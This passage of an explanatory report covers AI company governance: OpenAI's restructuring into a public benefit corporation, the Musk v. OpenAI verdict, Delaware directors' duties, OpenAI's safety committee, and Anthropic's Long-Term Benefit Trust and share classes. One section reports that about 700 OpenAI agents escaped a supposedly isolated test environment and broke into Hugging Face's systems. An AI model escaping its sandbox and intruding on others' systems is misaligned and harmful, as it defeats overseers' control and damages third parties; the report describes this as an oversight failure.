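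Under charity law, a buyer who wants such assets for private gain has to pay full market value, but the experts whom Transformer consulted could not say whether OpenAI owed its nonprofit closer to $1 billion or $100 billion. One reported plan would have given the nonprofit a stake worth about $37.5 billion. The experts also disagreed about compensation for the nonprofit's loss of control over the company. Michael Labriola, a partner at the law firm Wilson Sonsini, said removing this control would make OpenAI significantly more valuable to investors. Karen Blackistone, general counsel at an investment firm, saw no legal duty to pay for it separately. Rose Chan Loui and Jill Horwitz, who had both studied OpenAI's structure, thought the nonprofit should be compensated for everything of value it lost, including control.

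Someone had to press this claim on the nonprofit's behalf, and the events of 2023 had affected who was left to do it. Loui said it was commonly understood that the remaining directors were friendly to Altman and that those who had tried to protect the nonprofit's purpose had left. The attorney general of California could sue if the board failed in its duty, though Horwitz was not confident of that. She warned that "the law has a way of getting weak" when "you're talking about numbers like $150 billion."

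### The end of the cap

In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan for "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". It would remove the profit cap and make the nonprofit a large shareholder without control. The law held up better than Horwitz had feared, at least on control. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI said that the nonprofit would stay in charge, though the cap would still be removed.

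The restructuring took effect on October 28, 2025, well within the two years that the 2024 investors had allowed. Investors now held stock in a corporation with no limit on their returns. The donation warning no longer applied to them, because it was in the operating agreement of an LLC they no longer invested in. Instead of a claim to everything above the caps, the nonprofit now held 26% of the new company and a warrant that entitled it to more shares if the company reached a certain value.

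This gave the nonprofit something it could value and sell without waiting for investors to reach their caps. But if OpenAI becomes extraordinarily profitable, most of the further gains will now go to other shareholders.

The new investors wanted the profit cap removed, and they succeeded. The plan to end the nonprofit's control failed because two state officials, who had signed none of OpenAI's investment agreements, had the power to object. The officials also secured a new provision in the corporation's charter that gives the mission priority, but only on safety and security issues.

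### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk, who had given OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, tried to have a court undo the restructuring. He sued in a California state court in February 2024, dropped the case in June, and filed a similar one in federal court that August.

Musk mainly claimed that his donations had created a charitable trust, which legally requires property to be used for a stated charitable purpose. Fortune (2025) explained that the case would probably depend on whether he had made such a binding agreement with Altman and Brockman. He also accused the defendants of fraud and unjust enrichment (unfairly keeping a benefit), and Microsoft of helping them. He wanted tens of billions of dollars in damages, an end to the for-profit conversion, and the removal of Altman and Brockman from their posts. Shortly before the trial, he asked that any damages go to OpenAI's charity.

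OpenAI (2025) responded that there was no charitable trust for Musk to enforce, that he had no standing (the legal right to bring the claim), and that his fraud claims came too late. It also called the suit an attempt to damage a competitor of his AI company, xAI.

In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit while the case was pending, because the main question, whether a trust existed, "remains a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. But she thought an unlawful conversion could harm the public seriously enough to justify an early trial. In January 2026, she declined to rule for OpenAI without a trial, in an order FindLaw published as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*.

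She relied partly on Brockman's diary. In 2017 he mused about becoming a billionaire and wrote that "maybe we should just flip to a for profit" and "Making the money for us sounds great and all," The Republic reported. The entry shows that a founder was thinking about personal gain two years before OpenAI first asked investors to rank the mission above profit, but not that gain was the reason for what OpenAI did later. There was also evidence that Musk himself had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit, and OpenAI's lawyers argued that his donations came without conditions.

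Sutskever gave the clearest statement of how OpenAI's insiders could defend the changes. "The mission of OpenAI is larger than the structure," he testified, as quoted in ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). This belief is reasonable, since a legal structure is only a means to an end, but anyone who holds it can justify giving up any particular safeguard, including a profit cap or a mission-first clause, if they think the mission will benefit. Sutskever estimated his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion. He had also turned down a $6 million salary at Google to join the company and had voted to fire Altman, so it would be too simple to attribute his view to money.

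The jury reached its decision on May 18, 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation. All nine jurors agreed that Musk had waited too long to bring the two claims before them, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment (Law360, *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*). He had missed a three-year deadline (Fortune, 2026). OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the jury's role was advisory, but the judge accepted its finding the same day.

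Musk called this a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. He was right that the jurors had not judged the substance of his case, because they answered only the questions about timing. For the same reason, the verdict does not establish his claim that Altman and Brockman "did in fact enrich themselves by stealing a charity".

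The verdict therefore leaves open whether OpenAI's founders owed Musk a duty to keep to the original mission. Musk sued as a donor to the charity, not as a member of the LLC, so the case did not test whether the mission-first clause let managers give up investors' profits for the sake of the mission. A win for Musk might have led the judge to unwind the restructuring, but it would not have answered that question.

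The verdict suggests that donors will find it hard to enforce a mission that changes gradually. Musk sued four years after his last contribution, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*. A donor who sues at the first sign of commercial ambition may have little evidence of a breach, but waiting for better evidence may mean missing the deadline. The attorneys general were not parties to the case, and their agreements with OpenAI do not depend on its outcome.

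An appeal faces an obstacle because appeals courts are reluctant to overturn a jury's findings of fact. Fortune reported that the judge pointed out that the date by which Musk had to sue was a question of fact. She said there was so much evidence for the jury's finding that she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot".

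## What does a public benefit charter require of directors?

OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 moved its investors from an LLC, whose operating agreement put the mission first, into a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group PBC. The new company's directors take their duties from Delaware's PBC statute and from whatever OpenAI has added in the charter. The additions matter a great deal because the statute allows directors to put a mission first but doesn't require it.

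### The ordinary corporation

Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation can spend money on good causes if they can plausibly explain how stockholders will eventually gain. Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster controlled the classified advertising site craigslist. After eBay, which owned more than a quarter of craigslist, started a competing site, they adopted a "poison pill", a plan that makes it prohibitively expensive for a stockholder to build up a larger stake. They got into trouble because they justified the plan as a way to protect craigslist's culture of public service from future owners who would care more about profit, rather than as a way to benefit stockholders.

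The Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears the state's corporate disputes, struck down the plan in *eBay v. Newmark* (2010). It held that people who choose to run a for-profit corporation accept the duties that come with it, and that directors may not defend a policy whose admitted aim is to avoid maximizing the company's value for stockholders. Craigslist could keep giving away most of its listings, a practice eBay had not challenged.

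The duty is strictest when a company is up for sale. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco explain in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that under the *Revlon* doctrine, named after a 1986 case, directors selling control of an ordinary corporation must seek the best value reasonably available for its stockholders, and courts generally examine their conduct more closely than usual. Once Twitter's directors had decided to sell, this duty barred them from taking a lower bid from someone they trusted more than Musk.

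### The balancing duty

Since 2013, Delaware has offered the public benefit corporation (PBC) to founders who want more freedom than an ordinary corporation allows. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires a PBC's charter to name at least one specific public benefit, meaning a good effect (or a reduction in a bad one) on people, communities or interests other than stockholders. The benefit can be artistic, religious, scientific or technological, among other kinds, so a charter could name the development of safe AI.

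Directors must balance whatever public benefit the charter names with the interests of stockholders and of everyone the company materially affects. For an AI company, that includes people its models might endanger. Directors of an ordinary corporation are not instructed to consider those people.

Directors must consider the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. But under the statute, they owe no duty to anyone merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or might be harmed by what the company does. Directors still owe their fiduciary duties to the corporation and its stockholders.

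Stockholders who object to the balance directors strike can sue, but the legal standard is lenient toward directors. A director satisfies those duties if the decision is informed, free of conflicts of interest, and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's stock doesn't normally count as a conflict, so a director with $100 million in shares can vote to release a risky product that will raise the share price and still count as disinterested.

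Directors also face little risk of having to pay damages personally. A charter's protection against damages doesn't cover disloyalty or bad faith, but the PBC statute doesn't count a failure to balance as either, unless the director has a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise. Founders who want a stricter rule can write one into the charter.

At least every two years, a PBC must give its stockholders a statement on its public benefit and on the interests of the people it affects. The statement must include the board's objectives, its standards for measuring progress, facts about that progress, and an assessment of the company's success in meeting the objectives. The board chooses the standards, so it can choose ones it expects the company to meet. The company does not have to publish the statement or hire anyone to check it unless its charter or bylaws require it.

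Even a duty to publish may not achieve much if nobody enforces it. In *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (2015), J. Haskell Murray, a law professor at Belmont University, found that fewer than one in ten benefit corporations had complied in states that do require public reports. His study dates from the early years of these companies and measures whether they published reports, so it is weak evidence about how their directors make large decisions.

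Stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty only if together they own at least 2% of the shares. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%.

### The first court decision

Delaware courts first ruled on the duties of PBC directors on July 29, 2026, when the Court of Chancery decided *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*. The case concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that finances international students. According to the law firm Reed Smith, MPower ran short of cash in early 2025 and borrowed from two existing investors, one of which had two nominees on MPower's board. The investors could convert the debt into stock, which would raise their ownership from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other stockholders sued the independent committee of directors that had negotiated the deal, mainly alleging that it had not properly checked the market for better terms.

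Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook dismissed the claims. He held that PBC directors who approve a change of control don't have to get stockholders the best value. They "can and must balance" the three sets of interests, as the law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026) put it. Cook then held that the statute's protection for informed and disinterested decisions covered the committee. The stockholders had complained about money and had not challenged the committee's balancing as a whole.

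Simmerman and colleagues report that Cook read the "sound judgment" test as ruling out only corporate waste, roughly a deal so lopsided that no sensible businessperson could think the company got fair value. Few decisions would fail that test. Cook also suggested that courts might examine the sale of a PBC more closely, under what Reed Smith calls "PBC enhanced scrutiny", but he didn't need to settle the question.

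The directors won the first case on the balancing duty without the court closely examining how they had balanced competing interests. Cook's ruling should reassure a PBC board that wants to refuse a high bid from a reckless buyer, but also one that runs out of cash and hands control to whoever will lend. Nobody argued that MPower had neglected its students, so it is still unclear how a court would treat stockholders who sued on behalf of the mission.

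### Permission and priority

Two AI companies with identical PBC charters could respond very differently to the same safety reports, and both boards would probably satisfy the statute. One board could give up a tenth of its company's revenue to make its models safer, while the other could discuss the reports for an afternoon and give up nothing. Under OpenAI's old operating agreement, where the mission "takes precedence", a board that thought the mission required the sacrifice would have had to make it.

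Not For Private Gain, the coalition that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, warned the attorneys general in a May 2025 letter that directors of the proposed public benefit corporation would have no primary duty to the mission unless the company's charter changed the default.

PBC status is also easy to drop. Since 2020, a Delaware PBC can become an ordinary corporation through a normal charter amendment, which needs the board's approval and usually a majority of the voting shares. Musk set up his AI company, xAI, in 2023 as a benefit corporation in Nevada, which has its own version of the form. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had dropped the status without a public announcement by May 2024, within about three months of Musk's first lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its mission.

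xAI's directors never had to put safety first, so its change of status doesn't show that it became less careful. But a company hasn't promised much if it can drop its public benefit whenever its controlling stockholders find it inconvenient. A more durable charter needs a ranking of priorities that directors must follow and someone outside management who can stop them from removing it.

### OpenAI Group's safety rule

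OpenAI Group's charter states the nonprofit's mission as the company's public benefit. On safety and security issues, according to the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the company's directors must consider only that mission and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest".

On those issues, directors of OpenAI Group can't consider profit at all. This rule is stricter than the old precedence clause, which required managers to put the mission above profit but let them use profit to choose between options that served the mission equally well.

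The directors still balance interests on all other issues. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain regretted that the rule does not explicitly cover other decisions in which profit and mission can conflict, such as lobbying. OpenAI Group's directors could weigh stockholders' profits when deciding whether to oppose a bill on AI safety, unless someone established that the company's position on the bill was itself a safety issue.

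A lot therefore depends on what counts as safety and security. The memorandum's definition includes all actions and decisions that members of the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee take in that role. This is a little circular, but it might let the committee bring a doubtful matter under the rule by taking it up. How far the committee could go depends partly on a September 2024 board resolution and a contract between the nonprofit and the company. Not For Private Gain (2026) asks OpenAI to publish the resolution and the relevant contract language.

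A stockholder might also question whether OpenAI's rule is valid. The rule tells directors to ignore stockholders' interests in some decisions, but the PBC statute requires directors to balance those interests with the others. The statute's special requirements prevail where they differ from the rest of Delaware's corporation law, and OpenAI's rule rests on a general provision of that law, Section 141(a), which lets a charter change how a board manages a company.

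OpenAI could reply that the balancing duty applies to managing the company as a whole rather than to each decision, and that investors bought their stock subject to the charter. This reply seems fairly strong. The statute would also usually protect directors who followed the rule, because a person of sound judgment might approve waiting for a safer product.

### What the OpenAI Foundation can do

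The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, is the main guardian of OpenAI Group's mission. It holds a special class of shares, called Class N stock. While it keeps these shares, only it can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The company needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the business, or create most kinds of new shares that could vote on directors. OpenAI Group could not quietly drop its public benefit as xAI did. But the foundation's board can give up the Class N stock, so the arrangement depends on who sits on that board.

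Nearly all of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. The exception at the time of the restructuring was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the Safety and Security Committee. In November 2025 Not For Private Gain warned that the foundation's power to hire and fire would mean little if the overlapping directors were loyal mainly to the company.

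Directors who sit on both the foundation's board and the company's must consider only the mission on safety questions, whichever role they are in. On other questions, they must serve the mission as foundation directors and balance it against profit as company directors. California's remedy is annual training on fiduciary duties, which the company's own chief compliance officer provides with outside lawyers.

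The agreements with the attorneys general required a second director to serve only on the foundation's board. The foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card*, a highly critical review of the year after the restructuring, called this the bare minimum because nine of the foundation's 11 directors still served on both boards. Two of the nine, David Vélez and Robin Vince, had joined in July, and both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

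Such outside interests matter legally because the PBC statute protects only disinterested directors. Stock in OpenAI doesn't normally create a conflict, but a stake in a supplier might. The *Report Card* describes a $20 billion contract between OpenAI and Cerebras, a chipmaker in which Altman and fellow director Adam D'Angelo own stock. If they took part in approving the contract, the statute might not protect them for that decision.

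The Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce a model's risks, and it can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee belongs to the foundation, not the company, and its chair can attend every meeting of the company's board. In 2023, the nonprofit's board could fire the chief executive but had trouble staying in office afterward. The committee's power is much more specific, and it can hold back one model without having to find a new chief executive.

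Stockholders also have some power over the directors, because they can remove them by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. As long as the foundation owns 26% of the shares, a removal it doesn't support would need the votes of about nine-tenths of the remaining shares. The foundation would also choose the replacements. Still, a director who wants to stay on the board has some reason not to upset the largest investors.

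The foundation stands to gain from rapid growth. Its 26% stake was worth about $130 billion at the restructuring, which implies the company was worth $500 billion. The foundation will receive more shares under its warrant if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. A tenfold rise would value the company at about $5 trillion, ignoring any new shares. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the safety committee toward speed when the public needs caution. The committee's members wouldn't receive the money, but they might reasonably think that a richer foundation could do more good.

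### Who can enforce the terms

Members of the public can't sue to enforce these terms. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is supposed to benefit. For OpenAI, that means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Attorney General Kathy Jennings spent a year reviewing the recapitalization plan and hired an investment bank to examine it.

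Jennings and her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta, supervise charities, so they can pursue the foundation's directors for disloyalty to the mission. For example, they could intervene if the safety committee approved a dangerous model for commercial reasons. They can also hold OpenAI to the conditions on which they agreed not to oppose the restructuring. According to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, both reserved the right to go to court over a dispute. California's memorandum sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent.

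The memorandum also requires OpenAI to disclose information that an ordinary PBC could keep private. The company must report publicly on its mission at least once a year, and its senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's staff every quarter. The foundation must give 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission or weaker Class N rights. If the attorney general needs experts to review the change, the foundation pays for them.

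However, notice alone does not let an attorney general block a proposed change. One who opposed it would have three weeks to persuade OpenAI to drop it or to prepare a case. Both attorneys general are elected officials with many other responsibilities, and their successors may care less about AI.

The PBC statute gives stockholders a right to sue over balancing, but it would be odd for most of them to sue over the safety rule, because they would have to complain that directors had paid too much attention to stockholders' profits. A stockholder with a strong interest in safety might sue, and the foundation has enough shares to do so.

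### OpenAI's defense and its critics' verdict

Before OpenAI agreed to these conditions, a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect its charitable assets. OpenAI defended its plans in May 2025, ten days after announcing that the nonprofit would keep control. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), it told Bonta that the petition "advances serious misconceptions" about the company's charitable focus and its continuing commitment to its founding principles.

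Not For Private Gain, a separate letter to the attorneys general that month, questioned whether OpenAI would still have a legally enforceable obligation to put the mission first. Today's directors may be sincerely committed to the founding principles, but that does not meet the objection, because their successors may not be, and the balancing duty would allow both to act as they saw fit. The final charter met the objection for safety and security but not for the rest of the business.

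In November 2025, the coalition called the outcome "a substantial improvement over OpenAI's original restructuring proposal" but still considered the restructuring contrary to the charitable mission. The nonprofit had lost day-to-day control of the business, its claim to profits above the caps, and its right to govern AGI.

The coalition welcomed the company's adoption of the OpenAI Charter, in which OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. The attorneys general required the company to use the Charter's principles in carrying out its mission. However, OpenAI did not put the promise in the company's certificate of incorporation, which the coalition thought necessary to make it legally binding. Investors in OpenAI Group might be surprised by how far the promise goes, since keeping it could require the company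 to abandon its main business just as that business was about to become most valuable.

By September 2026 the coalition had reviewed 20 commitments that OpenAI had made to the attorneys general, and it rated only five as plainly met. It presumed that OpenAI was meeting another eight, mostly because nothing public suggested otherwise. It rated three as potentially breached, including the rule that directors consider only the mission on safety matters. The other four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due.

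The best evidence in OpenAI's favor is Kolter's testimony at the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. He said the safety committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed, and had caused other delays by requesting more information before its final review. He reported no pushback. This shows that the committee does more than approve what the company sends it. It is harder to tell how much the delays cost the company, because OpenAI has not explained when they happened or why.

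The coalition's main evidence on the other side was a security failure. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a supposedly isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 AI agents took part. OpenAI's staff had connected suspicious activity to the test on June 27 but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI patched it and resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later. OpenAI realized its models were behind the attack only after Hugging Face made it public.

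The decision to resume testing was surely a safety and security decision. But the coalition did not know whether the committee had heard about the earlier problems, and there is no public evidence that any director weighed profits against the mission. The staff may have misjudged the danger. Whatever its exact wording, the charter's rule controls what directors may consider, so it has no direct effect on a decision that never reaches them. An engineer under pressure to finish a test on time can let commercial concerns influence a decision long before the board meets.

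That makes the committee's staffing important. Its members are part-time directors, and the coalition found no public sign that the foundation had hired anyone to help them oversee the company. The foundation also had no chief executive. At the trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the foundation a "grantmaking organization" and said it was the company that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have meant to deny the foundation's role in oversight. The description is still odd, because the foundation's committee can stop the company from releasing a model.

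OpenAI responded to the break-in in August by announcing new safeguards and plans to update its rules for deciding when a model is safe to release. It also slowed some training and said the safety committee would oversee its investigation. The *Report Card* notes that California's attorney general also opened an investigation. A finding that the foundation's directors had failed in their duties could show whether the 2025 conditions have any effect in practice.

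### A public offering

In June 2026, OpenAI announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to regulators but had not decided when to sell shares (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). By September, reports pointed to an offering in 2027 or sooner.

A listing would make it much easier to sue over the balancing duty. OpenAI had a valuation of $852 billion in June, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, so the 2% of shares needed to sue would cost about $17 billion. Only a few very large investors could sue alone. After a listing, anyone with $2 million in shares could. Some of these new stockholders might sue to defend the mission, but the directors would also hear from many more people who thought they were giving too much weight to interests other than the stockholders' own.

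Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm that the foundation's Class N powers and the safety committee's contractual rights will survive an offering. The charter partly protects the Class N powers because the company can't weaken them without the foundation's approval. The committee's right to approve the company's safety decisions is in a separate contract, which the foundation and the company could agree to amend. OpenAI would have to give California's attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority.

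New investors might ask for such changes, much as SoftBank asked OpenAI to remove its profit cap. The foundation could refuse, but most of the people deciding for it would also be directors of the company seeking the money.

### The release example under both rules

In the earlier invented example, the $4 billion model carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, and the directors have the option of six more months of safety work. They have read the safety team's report and have no outside interest in the decision.

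| Company | May the directors wait? | May they release now? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corporation | Yes, if they can explain the delay as good for stockholders | Yes |
| PBC with no added ranking | Yes, even if stockholders lose in the long run | Yes |
| OpenAI Group | Yes | Only if they believe the mission favors it and the safety committee doesn't object |

At a PBC whose charter adds no ranking of interests, the directors could wait in order to protect people a catastrophe might kill. They could also decide that $4 billion for stockholders and the model's benefits to its users outweighed a small and uncertain risk. A stockholder who sued over either choice would have to show that no sensible person could have made it. The people at risk could not sue under the statute.

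OpenAI Group's directors would have to disregard stockholders' $4 billion, because releasing a model this dangerous is plainly a safety issue. Stockholders could hardly claim a breach if the directors delayed the release. The safety committee could also order the delay itself, even if the company's thresholds treated a 1 in 1,000 risk as acceptable.

The directors could still choose to release the model. The foundation's articles of incorporation, as quoted in Not For Private Gain, state that its purpose is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity" and do not mention safety. A director could sincerely believe that helping patients with the model during those six months matters more than reducing the risk.

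A director could also consider money as a means to the mission. The director may not argue that stockholders need the $4 billion, but could argue that OpenAI needs it to stay ahead of its rivals and so serve the mission. OpenAI's lawyers made a similar argument when they defended the restructuring at the trial.

To challenge the release, an attorney general would need to know which argument persuaded the directors. Not For Private Gain has proposed that the safety committee record its reasons when it makes each important decision. A director could still leave the real reason out of the record, but it would be harder to invent a better one after an accident.

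## How does Anthropic's Trust work, and who can overrule it?

Anthropic is also a Delaware PBC, and its stated public benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. On the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic describes its directors' duty as the ordinary duty to balance the three interests, without ranking them. OpenAI's main promise concerned which duty comes first, while Anthropic relied more on changing who elects the directors.

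### A different kind of stockholder

When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it started from how directors normally answer for their decisions. Stockholders elect directors, can remove them and can sue them, and companies often pay directors in stock. The public has none of these powers. PBC law lets directors weigh the public's interests, but directors who give those interests little weight don't risk losing their jobs or any money.

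Anthropic argued that this matters more for AI than for most products because of externalities, the costs or benefits of a deal for people who took no part in it. Customers can refuse a bad price and suppliers can charge more to cover a risk, but a person whom someone else's AI model might kill has no bargaining power. The larger the externalities, the less Anthropic expected ordinary corporate governance to protect the people affected.

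Anthropic's remedy was to create what it called "a different kind of stockholder". As part of its Series C funding round in 2023, it amended its charter to add a special class of shares, Class T, and gave them all to the Trust. These shares let the Trust elect and remove some of the company's directors. At first they also carried a very small financial claim, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an account by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three of the lawyers who designed the arrangement. By the time of the public offering, the shares carried no financial claim.

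The Trust's right to elect directors grew in stages, from one of five seats to two and eventually three. Under the 2024 charter, the last step would come on May 24, 2027, or eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Anthropic said it went slowly because it wanted to be able to correct an experimental design and because it thought a young company works best with few people to consult.

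Investors got something in the same round. Anthropic created a new board seat for investors from Series C onward to fill, so that they would always have a director of their own. (They no longer have one.)

### What the trustees must do

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, which Delaware law allows people to set up to pursue an aim rather than to benefit particular people. Most trusts have beneficiaries, such as a donor's grandchildren, who can go to court if the trustees misbehave. The Trust's purpose mirrors Anthropic's own, and its trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic "responsibly balances" stockholders' financial interests with the public benefit and the interests of people the company affects.

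The trustees therefore have their own duty to balance interests. The Trust gives them control, but its purpose doesn't require them to put safety first or set any other order of priority, and a trustee who ignored stockholders entirely would be departing from that purpose.

A purpose trust also needs someone to enforce it. Morley and colleagues explain that Anthropic can do so, as can groups of stockholders who have owned enough of the company for long enough, but these are the parties whose decisions the Trust is supposed to check. AI Lab Watch, a site that scrutinizes AI companies' safety commitments, worried in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (2024) that this was a loophole through which stockholders could control the trustees. It later reported an outside adviser's opinion that such provisions are normal in Delaware and matter only if the trustees break the rules. That seems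 plausible, but it leaves nobody outside the company and its stockholders with a clear right to complain that the trustees have been too timid, a role that two attorneys general have at OpenAI.

The Trust has five places for trustees. Anthropic's board chose the first group after a year-long search, and the trustees have chosen their own successors since then. They serve one-year terms, with no limit on renewals. The original design required them to consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about appointments. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) describes a lighter requirement in the final prospectus, under which the trustees give advance notice to the board's nominating committee.

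Anthropic describes the trustees as financially disinterested, and its prospectus, as quoted by Ortutay, states an aim to "minimize" their exposure to the company's financial performance. Nearly everyone else with power at Anthropic has a financial interest in it. Each of the seven co-founders owns about 240 million shares, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). At the offer price of $83, that is about $20 billion each, or $4 billion after they give away the 80% they have pledged.

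The trustees can ask Anthropic for any information or resources reasonably suited to their purpose. Anthropic can refuse for reasons such as protecting customers' confidential information or avoiding effort clearly out of proportion to the benefit. The trustees also receive advance notice of certain major steps, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the sale or transfer of a majority of the shares. The 2024 charter gave them five days' notice of such a share sale or transfer.

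### Five classes of stock

Anthropic had five classes of common stock when it went public in November 2026, and investors could buy only one of them. In the table, "general vote" means any vote put to stockholders as a whole, including the election of directors the Trust does not choose.

| Class | Who holds it | Voting rights | Share in profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | One vote per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
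| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders own (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Trust (one share) | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The founders' control rests on the single Class F share. Issuing new stock cannot dilute it, and the founders keep it no matter how much of their other stock they give away. If every other stockholder opposed them, the founders would still win 50.1% to 49.9%. They also vote their own Class A shares, which are roughly a tenth of the company. Anthropic warned buyers that holders of Class A stock generally can't affect the result of any stockholder vote, "regardless of how they vote".

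Some of the stock that leaves the founders' circle does so without its voting power. Dario Amodei votes the shares held by two charities under two irrevocable proxies, which are among the exhibits to the prospectus (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

Existing investors had a say in this. In September 2026 Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve the founders' special share, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The largest outside holders now have very little voting power for their money. Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, and Zinner reports that both hold Class N stock. So do the seven companies, Google among them, that bought another $26 billion of shares in a private sale alongside the offering. (Several of them also supply Anthropic with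 chips or computing power, and their contracts give them rights that their shares don't.)

The founders can lose control in two ways. If most of them can't agree on how to cast the Class F vote, it splits in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes, so a serious quarrel, perhaps over how much profit to give up for safety, would let ordinary investors decide. The Class F share also disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in their joint company for 90 days.

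After that, public stockholders would control the general vote but still could not change the board quickly. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report, explains that the board would divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, an old defense against hostile takeovers. The Trust's share does not expire. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

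### The seven board seats

Press reports usually say the Trust chooses four of Anthropic's seven directors. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), Bilanz's German version of a Wall Street Journal report, also says the Trust can stop company decisions. Anthropic is more careful on the cover of its prospectus, where it says the Trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove a majority of the board.

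Ortutay explains that the Trust elects three directors by itself. The general vote elects another three, and the founders can choose all of them because they hold a majority of that vote. The Trust nominates the seventh director, but appointing or removing that person requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control.

Each side can therefore keep the other's preferred candidate out of the seventh seat. If they can't agree, the seat stays empty and the board has three directors from each side. The Trust also can't remove the seventh director on its own. This could make the seventh director the most independent person on the board or the one most acceptable to the founders, depending on who compromised when the seat was last open.

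Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of its founders, sits on the nominating committee, which can veto the Trust's fourth choice. Nasdaq, which lists Anthropic's shares, normally requires companies to keep executives off such a committee, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder can elect most of the board. KSL reports that Anthropic qualifies because of the Trust, so the Trust's formal majority allows Amodei to serve on the committee.

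The Trust and investors both appeared to have more control over the board before the offering. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post, describes the board in early October. Common stockholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and investors with preferred stock had elected Yasmin Razavi. The other four seats belonged to the Trust, and loops mentions no consent requirement for filling them. The consent rule may be new, or it may have been in a side agreement that Anthropic had not yet published. The change for investors is clearer. They used to choose one director, and now they can't choose any against the founders' wishes.

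### Changing or abolishing the Trust

Before the offering, there were three ways to change the Trust's powers, according to Morley and colleagues. The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change. The trustees and the directors could also agree on one, but only until the Trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the powers without the trustees' consent.

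The last way to overrule the Trust was for a supermajority of stockholders to remove it. Anthropic called this power a "failsafe" and justified it by saying that the Trust was an experiment that might go wrong. The required supermajority rose as the Trust gained seats, and accounts from before the offering gave the threshold as 85%. At that level, stockholders with slightly more than 15% of the votes could block the Trust's removal.

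AI Lab Watch found that changing the charter's provisions on the Trust also required the votes of at least 75% of the board. On a board of five, that means four directors, so once the Trust had elected three, any two of them could block the change. But the trustees' own rules were in a separate, private trust agreement, and stockholders might have been able to change those rules without amending the charter.

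In the charter that Anthropic adopted in September 2026, loops found no provision that would let other stockholders override the Trust. The charter allowed the Trust's share to be converted into ordinary stock, but only if the trustees agreed. Any way of abolishing the Trust against the trustees' will therefore had to be in the trust agreement.

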